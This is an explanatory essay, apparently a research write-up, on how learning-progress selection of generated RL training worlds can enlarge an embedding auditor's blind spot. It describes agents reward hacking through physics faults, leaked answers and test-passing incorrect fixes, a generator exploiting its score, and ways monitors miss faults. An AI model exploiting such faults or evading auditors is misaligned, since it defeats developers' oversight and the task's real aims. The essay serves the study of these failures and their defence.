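# Can selecting generated training worlds for learning progress lead an embedding auditor to miss what matters?

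## World generators, learning-progress selection and embedding auditors

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by acting in an environment and shifting toward the actions that earn more reward. The environment may be a video game, a simulated kitchen, a mock online shop with a working database, or a code repository with a set of tests. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) define an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, the rules by which actions change the state, the observations that show the agent some of that state, and the reward. A training world is such an environment together with its task.

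A world generator is a model or program that produces training worlds, most of which people used to build by hand. Some generators are language models that write each world as code. Others are world models, which are neural networks that produce each video frame from the earlier frames and the agent's latest action.

A generator can make far more worlds than an agent has time to train in, so the developer has to choose among them. One common method is to keep the worlds from which the agent learns most. The developer may also want to check the generated worlds. One check that takes little compute uses a separate program to compare each world with a collection of ordinary worlds and flag those that look unusual. The selection and the check are not connected in the code, but they might still interact badly if the worlds that teach the agent most include many with a fault that the check cannot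 detect.

### Why developers generate worlds

Real environments are poor places to train agents because mistakes in them cost money or hurt people, and nobody can reset them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that many online services also offer no interface for software agents, and training needs thousands of interactions with each service. There are few hand-built substitutes. Of two collections they cite, one has three environments and the other has five.

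Agent World Model starts from 100 popular website domains. A language model invents scenarios, writes ten tasks for each, and writes the database, the tools the agent can call and the code that checks whether the agent succeeded. This produces 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, at about $57 per hundred samples.

Google DeepMind generates worlds as video. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) presented a world model that turns a text prompt into a scene that a user or an agent can move through in real time. They described such models as a route to an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated training environments. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained an agent inside Genie 3. After practicing in urban scenes, the agent improved on nearly all of the practice tasks and on most test tasks in natural landscapes it had never visited. Gemini, Google's general-purpose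 model, scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, so people supplied neither the worlds nor the grades. In October, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a successor, *Genie 4*, which adds sound, more realistic human motion and better physics.

### Choosing worlds by learning progress

An agent learns nothing from many generated worlds, either because it already succeeds every time or because it never succeeds and no attempt stands out as worth repeating. Developers choose which worlds the agent trains on using a learning-progress score, which estimates how much the agent would learn from a given world. Learning is hard to measure in advance, so several formulas for the score measure a stand-in, such as a middling success rate.

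Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest form of this arrangement in *Imagined Autocurricula*. They trained a world model on recorded play from simple video games and then froze it. Half the time, their agent trained on episodes that the frozen model imagined from random starting points. The other half, it returned to stored starting points where it had recently done better than it had predicted, on the theory that it had the most left to learn there. The generator and the score are separate. The agent revisits imagined worlds based on their scores and on how long ago it last trained on each one, so that old scores do not go unchecked for long.

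Other developers use the score more directly to guide how worlds are generated. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often an agent passes each of 100 seed tasks, then has a language model rewrite the task to be harder, easier or just different, aiming for a pass rate near 50%. Training on the rewritten tasks raised the largest agent's success on one set of command-line problems from 40.0% to 49.2%. In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a coding agent builds 3D scenes in a commercial game engine and uses reports on the learner's performance to adjust the next batch. The learner's success rate ended 18 points higher than with a fixed set of scenes. Gains of this size are the reason to expect more selection of this kind.

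### Why the check is automatic

There is too much material to read in full. Agent World Model's thousand environments average almost 2,000 lines of code, or about two million lines in all. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with 147 environments and 2,201,439 tasks, some built in-house and some from public releases. Learning progress guided the choice among them, and the agents trained on 30,509 of the tasks.

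*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that the maintainers of one coding benchmark spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, a little over half an hour for every task in the benchmark. At that rate, careful review of the 30,509 tasks in the Avalon run would take one engineer about eight years, and the full pool about six hundred. The comparison is rough because tasks differ, but no plausible correction would make reviewing the full pool practical.

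Reading a world may not reveal all its faults. Zarov's team audited its environments before training began and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Code review missed many kinds of fault that were first found in records of what the agents did. Sixty environments leaked some form of the reference answer to the agent.

Automatic checks exist, and most of them test whether a world works. Wu and colleagues admit a rewritten task only if its own reference solution passes its own tests. Li and colleagues judge that methods for checking correctness are well established, while those for measuring diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world remain under-researched. An embedding auditor is one candidate for that gap. It relies on an encoder, which is a trained network that turns a world (its frames, text or code) into a long list of numbers called an embedding.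 Similar inputs get nearby embeddings. The auditor works as follows:

1. The developer assembles a reference set of worlds that people have looked over and consider ordinary.
2. The encoder embeds every world in the reference set.
3. The encoder embeds each newly generated world.
4. The auditor computes a typicality score, which is high when the new embedding lies close to the reference set.
5. Worlds that score below a chosen threshold go to a person for review.

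An embedding auditor is appealing because nobody has to list the possible faults beforehand. Wang and colleagues already embed the scenario descriptions of their generated worlds, though they do so to remove near-duplicates, not to find faults.

### A household example

Suppose a generator produces furnished apartments for a simulated household robot. In one world the task is to put a mug in a cupboard, and the robot gets its reward once the mug's position is inside the cupboard. The robot is meant to open the door, lift the mug and set it on the shelf.

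Some of these worlds have faulty physics that lets an object pass through a thin surface if the robot presses it hard enough. The robot can then push the mug through the closed door and collect the full reward. The designers would want to know, because a robot with that habit will push mugs against real cupboards. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become "very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation."

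Now suppose the auditor embeds a few still frames from each apartment. The frames show a counter, a mug and a closed cupboard, like thousands of frames in the reference set. The fault is in what happens when two objects touch, which no single frame shows. A few of the faulty worlds do contain a visible sign, such as a mug half sunk into the counter, and the auditor flags those because they look odd.

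The example is invented, but its parts are plausible. DeepMind acknowledges that in Genie 4 "visual details and object permanence can still shift or drift over time," according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. The rule-based checks in *SimWorld Studio* include whether objects overlap, have support beneath them and stay within bounds. A scene could pass all of those and still let a mug move through a door. Web environments have a similar problem. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tests 500 generated sites on the premise that a site can look plausible without working for training.

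### The blind spot, and what can change around it

The physics fault is a hidden property, meaning a feature of a world that designers would want to know about but that the typicality score does not reveal. The blind spot is the set of worlds that have a hidden property but that the auditor scores as typical. In the example, these are the apartments where mugs pass through doors but the frames look fine.

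Three quantities around the blind spot are easy to confuse. One is the share of training worlds that have the fault, *h*. Another is the catch rate, *c*, meaning the share of the faulty worlds that the auditor flags. The last is the share of all worlds that the auditor flags, *f*, which also includes false alarms: sound worlds that merely look odd. If the auditor flags a share *a* of the sound worlds, then

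blind-spot share: *b* = *h*(1 − *c*)

flagged share: *f* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*a*

The table works through some made-up figures for 10,000 apartments. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| | Faulty worlds | Faulty worlds flagged | Blind-spot worlds | Sound worlds flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 100 (25%) | 300 | 480 (5%) | 580 |
| More faulty worlds | 1,200 | 300 (25%) | 900 | 440 (5%) | 740 |
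| Lower catch rate | 400 | 40 (10%) | 360 | 480 (5%) | 520 |
| Fewer false alarms | 400 | 100 (25%) | 300 | 192 (2%) | 292 |

When faulty worlds become more common, the blind spot triples even though the auditor's catch rate stays the same. The number of flags also rises, which a developer could easily take as a sign that the auditor is working. When the catch rate falls, the blind spot grows without any increase in faulty worlds. When only false alarms fall, the number of flags drops by half, although nothing has got worse.

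A developer can read *f* directly from the auditor's output, but measuring *h* and *c* takes separate work, such as running agents in a sample of apartments and examining how they earned their reward. Even then, the results depend on the agent. For 49 bug-fixing tasks, Rajan had language models try to write incorrect fixes that would still pass the tests. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and a stronger one succeeded on 57.8% of the same tasks. A low count of faulty worlds may therefore only mean that the agent used to look for them was weak.

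A shift toward typical-looking worlds is not in itself a problem. A generator may produce apartments with no floor or no reachable cupboard, in which the robot learns nothing. Selection for learning progress removes them, so the remaining worlds look more typical and the auditor raises fewer flags. If those remaining worlds are fine, selection has improved the training set. Looking unusual is also a poor guide to harm. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) examined synthetic training data in which a classifier could detect a statistically real trace of artificial origin, and tested whether models exploited it. It found no measurable difference in their reliance on shortcuts.

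### Incidental drift

Incidental drift is a rise in the share of blind-spot worlds caused by selecting for something other than the auditor's score. In the household case, the generator could keep producing faulty apartments at the same rate, with frames that look as ordinary as before. But if the robot's success climbs quickly once it discovers the trick with the door, those apartments may get high learning-progress scores and appear in training more often.

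This differs from rewarding a generator for passing the audit. That reward directly favors apartments that look normal whatever their physics, so the generator should get better at making them over time. The coding agent in *SimWorld Studio* faces similar pressure from its own checks, because it revises each scene in response to physics rules and to a vision-language model that grades screenshots. If a developer added an embedding auditor to that loop, the agent would also revise scenes to improve their typicality scores.

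An agent that set out to deceive the auditor would need some information about the auditor, a reason to mislead it, and a way to affect the worlds or frames under review. The robot that shoves a mug through a door needs none of these. It does so because it is rewarded for it, and it would do the same if no auditor existed.

The distinction matters for the remedy. The standard precaution against a generator that games its audit is a held-out monitor, whose output is not used in training or selection decisions. This removes the incentive to look normal but would do nothing about incidental drift, which by definition does not depend on the auditor's score. It is also less obvious that a Goodhart effect, in which optimization weakens the link between a measure and what it stands for, can affect a measure that nobody optimizes.

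To test whether selecting only for learning progress raises the blind-spot share, developers can compare *b* for two sets of training worlds, using the same generator, auditor and flagging threshold for both. One set is a random sample of the generator's output, and the other is selected by learning-progress score. Neither selection uses the auditor's results. Each world counts as many times as the agent trains on it, because selection methods often return to the same high-scoring worlds. The robot might learn a great deal from faulty apartments, or it might master the trick within a few attempts, after which it would have little left to learn from them and their scores would fall.

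## What a learning-progress score selects for

Whether the faulty apartments keep high scores depends on the scoring formula. Developers use several formulas, and the scores they produce differ most for worlds where the agent nearly always succeeds. The faulty apartments become such worlds once the robot has mastered the trick with the cupboard door.

### Regret

Research on choosing or building training worlds to suit an agent's current ability goes by the name of unsupervised environment design. Many of its methods look for worlds with high regret, the gap between the best result possible in a world and the result the agent gets now:

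regret = *U*(π\*) − *U*(π)

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π\* is the best policy for that world, and *U* is a policy's expected total reward. Regret is zero in a world the agent has mastered, and also in an impossible world, because even the best policy fails there. High regret therefore points to worlds that can be solved but where the agent still does badly.

Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every world, and a developer who had those policies would have little need to train the agent, so in practice developers approximate regret. PAIRED, an early method, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' results. Most later methods use only one agent and estimate regret from the errors in its predictions.

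### Scores built from prediction errors

Many reinforcement learning agents keep a value estimate, *V*(*s*), which predicts how much reward is still to come from state *s*. After each step, the training program compares that prediction with what happened:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

This is the temporal-difference error. The reward at step *t* is *r*ₜ, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot is in front of the closed cupboard, and the value estimate for that state is 0.2. The robot pushes the mug through the door, the episode ends, and it gets a reward of 1. The error is 1 − 0.2 = +0.8, because the outcome was much better than predicted.

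A single step says little about a whole world, so the program also adds up later errors, which fade at a rate set by another number, λ:

*A*ₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) scored each game level by the average absolute value of *A*ₜ over an episode, so good and bad surprises counted equally. They reasoned that an agent predicts accurately both in levels it always fails and in levels it always solves, so its errors should be largest at the edge of its ability.

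The agent then returns to old levels with a probability that mixes two considerations:

chance of replay = (1 − ρ) × score share + ρ × staleness share

A level's staleness share grows with the time since the agent last played it. Its score share depends only on its rank by score. In the basic version, the top level gets a weight of 1, the next ½, the next ⅓, and so on. With 100 stored levels, the top ten get 56% of the score-based draws and the bottom fifty get 13%. A property that raises scores only slightly can therefore greatly affect training if it moves levels up the ranking. The method improved results on unseen levels in 10 of 16 games.

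A year later, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, changed the score to bring it closer to regret. They worried that counting errors in both directions would push the agent toward erratic policies. Their positive value loss keeps only the good surprises:

positive value loss = average over the episode of max(*A*ₜ, 0)

They acknowledged that this estimate is biased and leads to "optimistic sampling of levels." They proposed an alternative, maximum Monte Carlo, which averages *R*ₘₐₓ − *V*(*s*ₜ), where *R*ₘₐₓ is the agent's best result so far on that level. In theory, an agent trained only on levels with the highest true regret ends up with the smallest possible worst-case regret if training settles into an equilibrium, which is not guaranteed.

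### Learnability

A simpler score ignores predictions and uses only the agent's success rate, *p*:

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

The first factor, *p*, is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to reinforce. The second, 1 − *p*, is the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so it reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *p* = 0.5, where the agent is least consistent. The peak is broad. A world the agent solves 72% of the time scores 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, or 81% of the maximum, and one it solves 80% of the time scores 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16.

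A one-step world shows how these formulas relate. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the agent predicts a value of *v*. A success produces an error of 1 − *v*, and a failure produces a negative error, which positive value loss counts as zero. If the success rate is *p*, the average score is *p*(1 − *v*). When the agent predicts its own success rate correctly, *v* equals *p* and the score equals the learnability. If the agent cannot tell worlds apart and predicts the same value everywhere, the score rises with the success rate.

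| Success rate | Regret (1 − *p*) | Learnability | Positive value loss if the agent always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

With poor predictions, positive value loss ranks these worlds in the opposite order from regret, and the mastered world comes out on top.

### What the approximations track in practice

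In *No Regrets* (2024), Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found this pattern in an agent trained to drive a simulated robot to a goal using distance readings from nearby obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved, and compared each level's scores with its success rate. The correlation with success was 0.61 for maximum Monte Carlo and 0.51 for positive value loss. Regret falls as success rises in a solvable level, so scores that tracked regret would have had negative correlations. Rutherford and colleagues write in their summary of the work that the scores are highest where the agent solves the level perfectly.

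They suspected that the value estimates were the problem, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings cannot predict well how an episode will end. Regret itself worked well when they limited the choice to levels known to be solvable. Scoring those levels by 1 − *p*, which is close to true regret, produced an agent that did about as well as one trained with learnability. Without that restriction, the same score performed poorly because it gave high scores to impossible levels. Developers seldom know which levels are solvable, so they can rarely apply the restriction.

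The paper's own method is to try the agent on thousands of random levels, keep those with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), and mix them with fresh random levels during training. Agents trained this way did better on their worst levels than agents trained with the older scores. The method requires extra attempts to measure each level's success rate, and it applies only where an attempt either succeeds or fails and the world behaves the same way each time.

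In January 2026, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, went back to prediction errors but reversed the direction. They argued that hard levels are the ones that go worse than expected, and positive value loss ignores those. Maximum Monte Carlo has a related weakness, since it needs the agent to have done well on a level at least once before the score can rise. Their replacement, maximized negative advantage, looks for promising positions that the agent fails to turn into reward:

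shortfall = highest prospect reached in the next *n* steps − prospect after *n* steps

A prospect is the reward collected since the starting step plus the value estimate for what remains, with the usual discounting. When the robot is holding the mug in front of an open cupboard, its prospect might be 0.9. If it then drops the mug behind the counter, its prospect might fall to 0.1, a shortfall of 0.8. The full score averages shortfalls over different values of *n* and over the episode. The score is zero for any level the agent has never solved, because an overconfident value estimate could otherwise give impossible levels high scores.

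The new score beat both older ones in ordinary mazes, and by a larger margin in mazes that sometimes required the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door. Few random mazes need the key, and these are the hardest to learn. Replay with either of the older scores did extremely poorly there, while replay with the new score did best among the methods that rely on random levels. Learnability also did poorly, possibly because it uses only the final outcome. So the choice among these scores is not settled, and a finding about what one of them selects for may not apply to another.

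### Imagined Autocurricula

The formulas above assume that the reward is correct. It usually is in a game engine, but a world model has to predict it. Imagined Autocurricula, which trains an agent inside a frozen world model, shows how the formulas work with predicted rewards.

Güzel and colleagues started with a million recorded steps from each of five games, covering 200 levels per game and a mix of expert, middling and random play. They trained a diffusion model that makes each small video frame by cleaning up noise in five passes, guided by the last four frames and actions. They also trained a network to predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. This network makes several predictions at once, and the agent trains on their average. Both models stay fixed while the agent learns.

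Half of the agent's episodes begin from random starting states and half from stored ones. All starting states come from the recordings. The program picks a random episode length the first time it uses a state and reuses that length on every replay.

The score is another version of the positive error:

*P*ₜ = max(0, δₜ) + γλ max(0, δₜ₊₁) + (γλ)² max(0, δₜ₊₂) + …

score = average of *P*ₜ over the episode

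Positive value loss adds up the errors, then discards the total if it is negative. The version in Imagined Autocurricula discards each negative error before adding, so a later negative error cannot cancel an earlier positive one. Suppose a mug flickers into the cupboard and out again, raising the value estimate by 0.4 and then lowering it by 0.4. With no discounting, positive value loss gives this two-step episode a score of 0, while the Imagined Autocurricula version gives it 0.2. Unstable scenery could therefore get a high score without teaching the agent anything.

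Güzel's team tested the agents in the real games, on levels that weren't in the recordings. The agents beat the best of six methods that learn directly from recorded play in all five games, by margins from 17% in CoinRun to 47% in Jumper. Some of this gain came from the score, not just from having a world model. In Ninja, agents that trained in the same world model with random starting states averaged 4.33 points, no better than the best of the other methods, and selecting the starting states by score raised the average to 5.15. Each figure comes from only three training runs.

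### When the reward is wrong

A score that counts only better-than-expected outcomes responds unevenly to the world model's mistakes. If the reward network predicts a reward for a coin that the agent never reached, the error is positive and the starting state's score rises. If it predicts no reward for a coin that the agent did collect, the error is negative and doesn't affect the score. Starting states that lead to false rewards should therefore accumulate near the top of the store. This is an inference from the formula, since Güzel's team did not compare imagined rewards with real ones.

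The effect might not last. As the agent returns to such a state, its value estimate should rise to match the false reward, the surprise should shrink, and the score should fall. But this correction works only if the agent can predict the reward. A reward that arrives at random in half of all attempts keeps producing good surprises however long the agent trains. The results in the real games also suggest that the problem was limited, since agents trained mainly on false rewards would probably not have beaten all six alternatives.

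The faulty apartments are a harder case because they look like the sound ones. The robot bases its predictions on what it observes, so until the mug touches the door it should expect about the same reward in both. Suppose it expects a reward of 0.5, succeeds half the time in sound apartments, and succeeds 95% of the time in faulty ones. By the one-step formula, positive value loss is 0.475 for a faulty apartment and 0.25 for a sound one, so this score would send the robot to the faulty apartments. Learnability would send it to the sound ones, because it is about 0.05 for a faulty apartment and 0.25 for a sound one.

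Learnability can still favor a world with a fault. If the cupboard door is jammed, the robot should never succeed, and the apartment should score zero. But if a fault lets the robot get the mug through the jammed door half the time, the apartment gets the highest possible score. Mead's team assigns zero to unsolved levels, but that rule would not remove this apartment either, because the training program would record the false success as a solution.

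### Replaying worlds and changing the generator

In Prioritized Level Replay and Imagined Autocurricula, the score affects only how often the agent trains on each world. Selection doesn't change the generator, so it can make the generator's existing faults more common in training but cannot create new ones. Random sampling also weakens this effect. If 4% of random starting states had a fault and 20% of selected ones did, an agent that trained equally on both would encounter the fault in 12% of its starting states.

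Other methods use the score to decide what to build next. POET (2019) keeps a collection of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and makes altered copies of them. It keeps a copy only if a walker's return on it falls between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives a bonus to courses unlike the earlier ones. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaces these hand-set rules with positive value loss. Its method, ACCEL, takes a level that the agent has just replayed, makes a few random edits, and tries the agent on the result. If the edited level scores high enough, ACCEL adds it to the store and may later edit it to make more levels.

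ACCEL edits levels at random, but the edits accumulate because each generation starts from the levels that survived the last. The method assumes that levels a few edits apart have similar regret. An edited level also keeps everything the edits did not change. If an apartment scored highly because of its faulty door, most of its edited versions would have the same door, and the fault could become far more common than it was originally.

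A language model can make larger changes than random edits do. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had one write new levels for Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. The program picks a parent level by its learnability and gives the language model a description of that level and the agent's success rates. The language model, whose weights stay fixed, then writes code for a new level. Agents trained this way averaged 48.55 points in the ordinary game, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. When the language model received neither the parent level nor the success rates, the average fell to 41.12, so the benefit depended on this feedback.

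The score can also change the generator's weights. PAIRED trains its generator this way, and so do self-play methods that reward a language model for proposing tasks of the right difficulty. A fault that raises scores can then become more common in everything the generator makes, including worlds with no faulty ancestor. The 2021 paper by Jiang and colleagues describes car-racing experiments in which PAIRED's generator learned to exploit its score. PAIRED rewards tracks on which the second agent beats the first, and the generator settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. The first agent ended up driving badly even on easy tracks.

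### How the selected worlds changed

Several experiments tracked features of the training worlds that are not part of the score. ACCEL started with empty rooms, and its random edits could add or remove blocks. The mazes it kept soon had many more blocks and longer routes to the goal than those from the other methods. In a similar test with lava, which ends the episode on contact, ACCEL again started with empty rooms but ended up with more lava than the other methods. In the walking task, a growing share of ACCEL's stored courses combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. ACCEL selected only for positive value loss, without the bonus that POET uses to push courses toward such extremes.

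Random edits could also explain the maze result. An empty room has no blocks to remove, so edits would raise the block count at first even without selection. The 2021 experiments by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence, because their replay method drew levels from a fixed random generator and did not edit them. Block counts and route lengths still rose as training went on, so selection by score was enough to change what the agent saw.

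All these features make a world harder, so it is not surprising that they increased as the agents improved. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations. Agents from every stage of training could solve its 27th generation, but only those from later stages did well on the 63rd. These results show that unselected content can change a great deal, but not that physics faults would become more common, because a fault does not necessarily make a world harder.

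Imagined Autocurricula reports a different shift, toward longer episodes. In CoinRun, selected episodes were about as long as random ones for the first four million steps. After that, they became much longer, even though the agent earned less reward in them than in random episodes. Güzel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agent had moved on to harder problems. The scoring formula may also have contributed, because it adds up positive errors and never subtracts negative ones, so a longer episode has more to add. If small positive errors were equally common throughout and γλ were 0.95, a 22-step episode would score about three times as high as a 5-step one. That would not explain why the shift came so late, so it is probably not the only cause.

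In the Craftax experiment, the agent's average success rate on its training levels stayed near 50%, while the levels changed a great deal. Early levels supplied finished workstations and plenty of materials. Later ones took these away, added monsters, or required the agent to reach a deeper floor. The language model had instructions to adapt levels to the agent's ability, so this change was partly intended. But a steady success rate is weak evidence that the levels' content is steady.

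The researchers paid less attention to validity than to difficulty. The program ran each new Craftax level briefly and rejected code that crashed, but this doesn't establish that a level teaches what it was described as teaching. The researchers also found one way the score could mislead. Craftax gives many small rewards for things like eating and collecting wood, and agents would pursue these and ignore the level's goal. The resulting low success rate made the level look too hard. The researchers had to add a large bonus for reaching the goal before the success rate reflected the level's difficulty.

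Mitsides and colleagues also warn about levels whose outcome is mostly luck. If chance keeps the success rate near 50%, learnability stays near its maximum, and the program keeps choosing the level even though the agent learns nothing from it. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes, because a level decided by luck would show no progress. This measure would also lower the score of an apartment with a faulty door once the robot had fully mastered the trick of using it, but not while the robot was still improving.

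Training a generator's weights can also reduce variety. Mead and colleagues trained one generator to lay out a whole maze before the agent entered it. Its mazes were much less varied, and its agents did far worse than those from any other method they tried. They got more variety from a generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so the agent's movements affect the layout. In mazes with keys and doors, that generator also outperformed all the replay methods, and its lead grew as the mazes got larger. It took about four times as long to train.

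## What an embedding auditor can and cannot see

Selection can greatly change the content of the training worlds while the learning-progress scores stay steady. Whether an embedding auditor detects the change depends largely on which encoder the developer chooses and which formula they use for distance from the reference set.

### Building the auditor

Developers can start from an existing encoder. For still images, two common ones are CLIP, trained to match pictures to captions, and DINOv2, trained on pictures alone. For video, developers can use I3D, trained to recognize human actions, or VideoMAE-v2, trained to fill in hidden parts of clips. Worlds made of code or text need a text encoder. Each encoder produces an embedding, *z*, with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

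*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors that work as outlined earlier, with a threshold that most ordinary inputs pass. A threshold that passes 95% of sound worlds sets the false-alarm rate, *a*, at 5% but does not determine the catch rate, *c*.

Two distances are in common use. The Mahalanobis distance compares the new embedding with the center of the reference set:

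*D*(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the reference embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ makes a deviation count less in directions where the reference worlds differ a lot. If the reference set falls into groups, such as kitchens and bedrooms, the developer can give each group its own center and use the distance to the nearest one.

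The nearest-neighbor distance ignores the center and looks for similar individual worlds:

*D*ₖ(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

where *z*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest reference embedding. With either formula, the typicality score can simply be the distance with a minus sign in front.

Suppose an encoder gives each apartment two numbers, brightness and clutter. The reference set has four apartments, at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so their average is (0, 0). Brightness has a variance of 9, clutter has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so the Mahalanobis distance from the average is √(brightness²/9 + clutter²). The table gives the distances for three new apartments.

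| New apartment | Embedding | Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bright | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Very dark | (−3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Medium brightness, cluttered | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 |

Both formulas give the bright and dark apartments the same score, even though they are opposites, because each score measures only how far a world is from the reference set, not in which direction. If the training set shifted from bright apartments to dark ones, the typicality scores would not change. The cluttered apartment has the same Mahalanobis distance as the other two, but the nearest-neighbor formula rates it the strangest of the three because no reference apartment has medium brightness.

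The reference set can also cause errors. Liu and colleagues found that some ordinary training images have extreme embeddings, which lie closer to certain unfamiliar images than to other ordinary images. An unfamiliar image can then pass because it resembles an oddity in the reference set. When they pulled the extreme coordinates back toward the center, detection improved most for unfamiliar images that were close to the ordinary ones. Such cases are hard for any detector based on distance, and a faulty apartment that looks like a sound one is one of them.

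### Differences the encoder discards

An embedding auditor cannot distinguish two worlds that have the same embedding, whatever formula it uses. For example, if the encoder receives only still frames, an apartment with solid cupboard doors can have the same embedding as one with permeable doors.

An encoder can also lose a difference that is obvious in its input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They tested whether the Mahalanobis distance on its embeddings could pick out dogs, which the network had never seen. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random image from the trained classes gets a higher typicality score than a random dog image. The result was 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The classifier did not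 need to tell cats from dogs to tell cats from airplanes and trucks, and its embeddings of the two animals overlapped almost completely.

To find out how much information larger encoders lose, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and three collections of images from outside it. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, which they called an oracle, on labeled embeddings of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, then tested it on embeddings it had not seen. A real auditor has no such labels, so the oracle should do at least as well as any practical detector working from the same embeddings. The team treats the oracle's remaining error as irreducible, though this bound is approximate because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. On the harder collections, even the oracle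 could not separate the two kinds of image cleanly.

Larger encoders trained on more data lose less information, but the improvement is slow. The largest version of DINOv2 in the comparison still had more than 5% irreducible error on the collection most similar to ImageNet. The same limit applies to faults in training worlds because it comes from the embedding, not the kind of image. The figures do not apply directly, since these tests used unfamiliar categories of photographs.

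An encoder trained on captions, such as CLIP, loses other visual details. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), researchers searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs," images that CLIP embeds almost identically although they look clearly different. Each pair had to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 between its CLIP embeddings and below 0.6 between its DINOv2 embeddings. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction.) The researchers used these pairs to write 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly.

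The researchers sorted the missed differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, and the position and state of objects. They tested ten CLIP-type models on matching images with descriptions, using 15 pairs for each pattern. The original CLIP got 19.3% of the pairs right and the best newer model got 39.3%. Larger models and more data clearly helped with only two of the patterns, color and the state of an object. No model got more than 26.7% of the orientation pairs right.

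These results are old, and they are weak evidence of how common such pairs are, since the researchers searched for failures. They show that a blind spot is specific to a particular encoder. DINOv2 kept the differences that CLIP lost in every pair, because the search required it. An auditor built on CLIP might give the same score to an apartment with the mug on the shelf and one with the mug under it, while an auditor built on DINOv2 might score them differently.

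### Differences the distance measure swamps

An auditor can miss a difference that the embedding records if the distance formula combines it with too much unrelated variation. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 uncorrelated directions, each following a bell curve across the reference set, and one of them records whether doors are solid. A faulty apartment lies five standard deviations from the mean in that direction and is ordinary in the other 999. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an auditor that used only the door direction would flag 99.9% of these apartments.

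The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up the squared deviations in all 1,000 directions. For sound apartments, the total averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The faulty door adds only 25 on average. At the same false-alarm rate, the auditor would now flag about 14% of the faulty apartments, even though the encoder has recorded the fault very clearly.

Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect with the same four ImageNet networks. They combined the ordinary and unfamiliar embeddings and found their principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. They then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so most of their avoidable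 error came from irrelevant directions.

A developer could not simply adopt this improvement, because choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images. In one network, the 32 directions that improved detection of one collection also worsened detection of the other two. An auditor tuned to detect permeable doors might therefore get worse at detecting, say, drawers that open by themselves. This weakens the main attraction of an embedding auditor, which is that nobody has to list the possible faults beforehand.

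Describing the reference set more accurately does not necessarily help either. Li and colleagues started with a covariance matrix estimated from ImageNet embeddings and gradually replaced it with a generic one that treats all directions alike. Detection of unfamiliar images steadily improved, even as the description of ordinary ones got steadily worse. A developer who judges an auditor by how well it models ordinary worlds could therefore choose one that is worse at detecting unfamiliar worlds.

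### Appearance and motion in video

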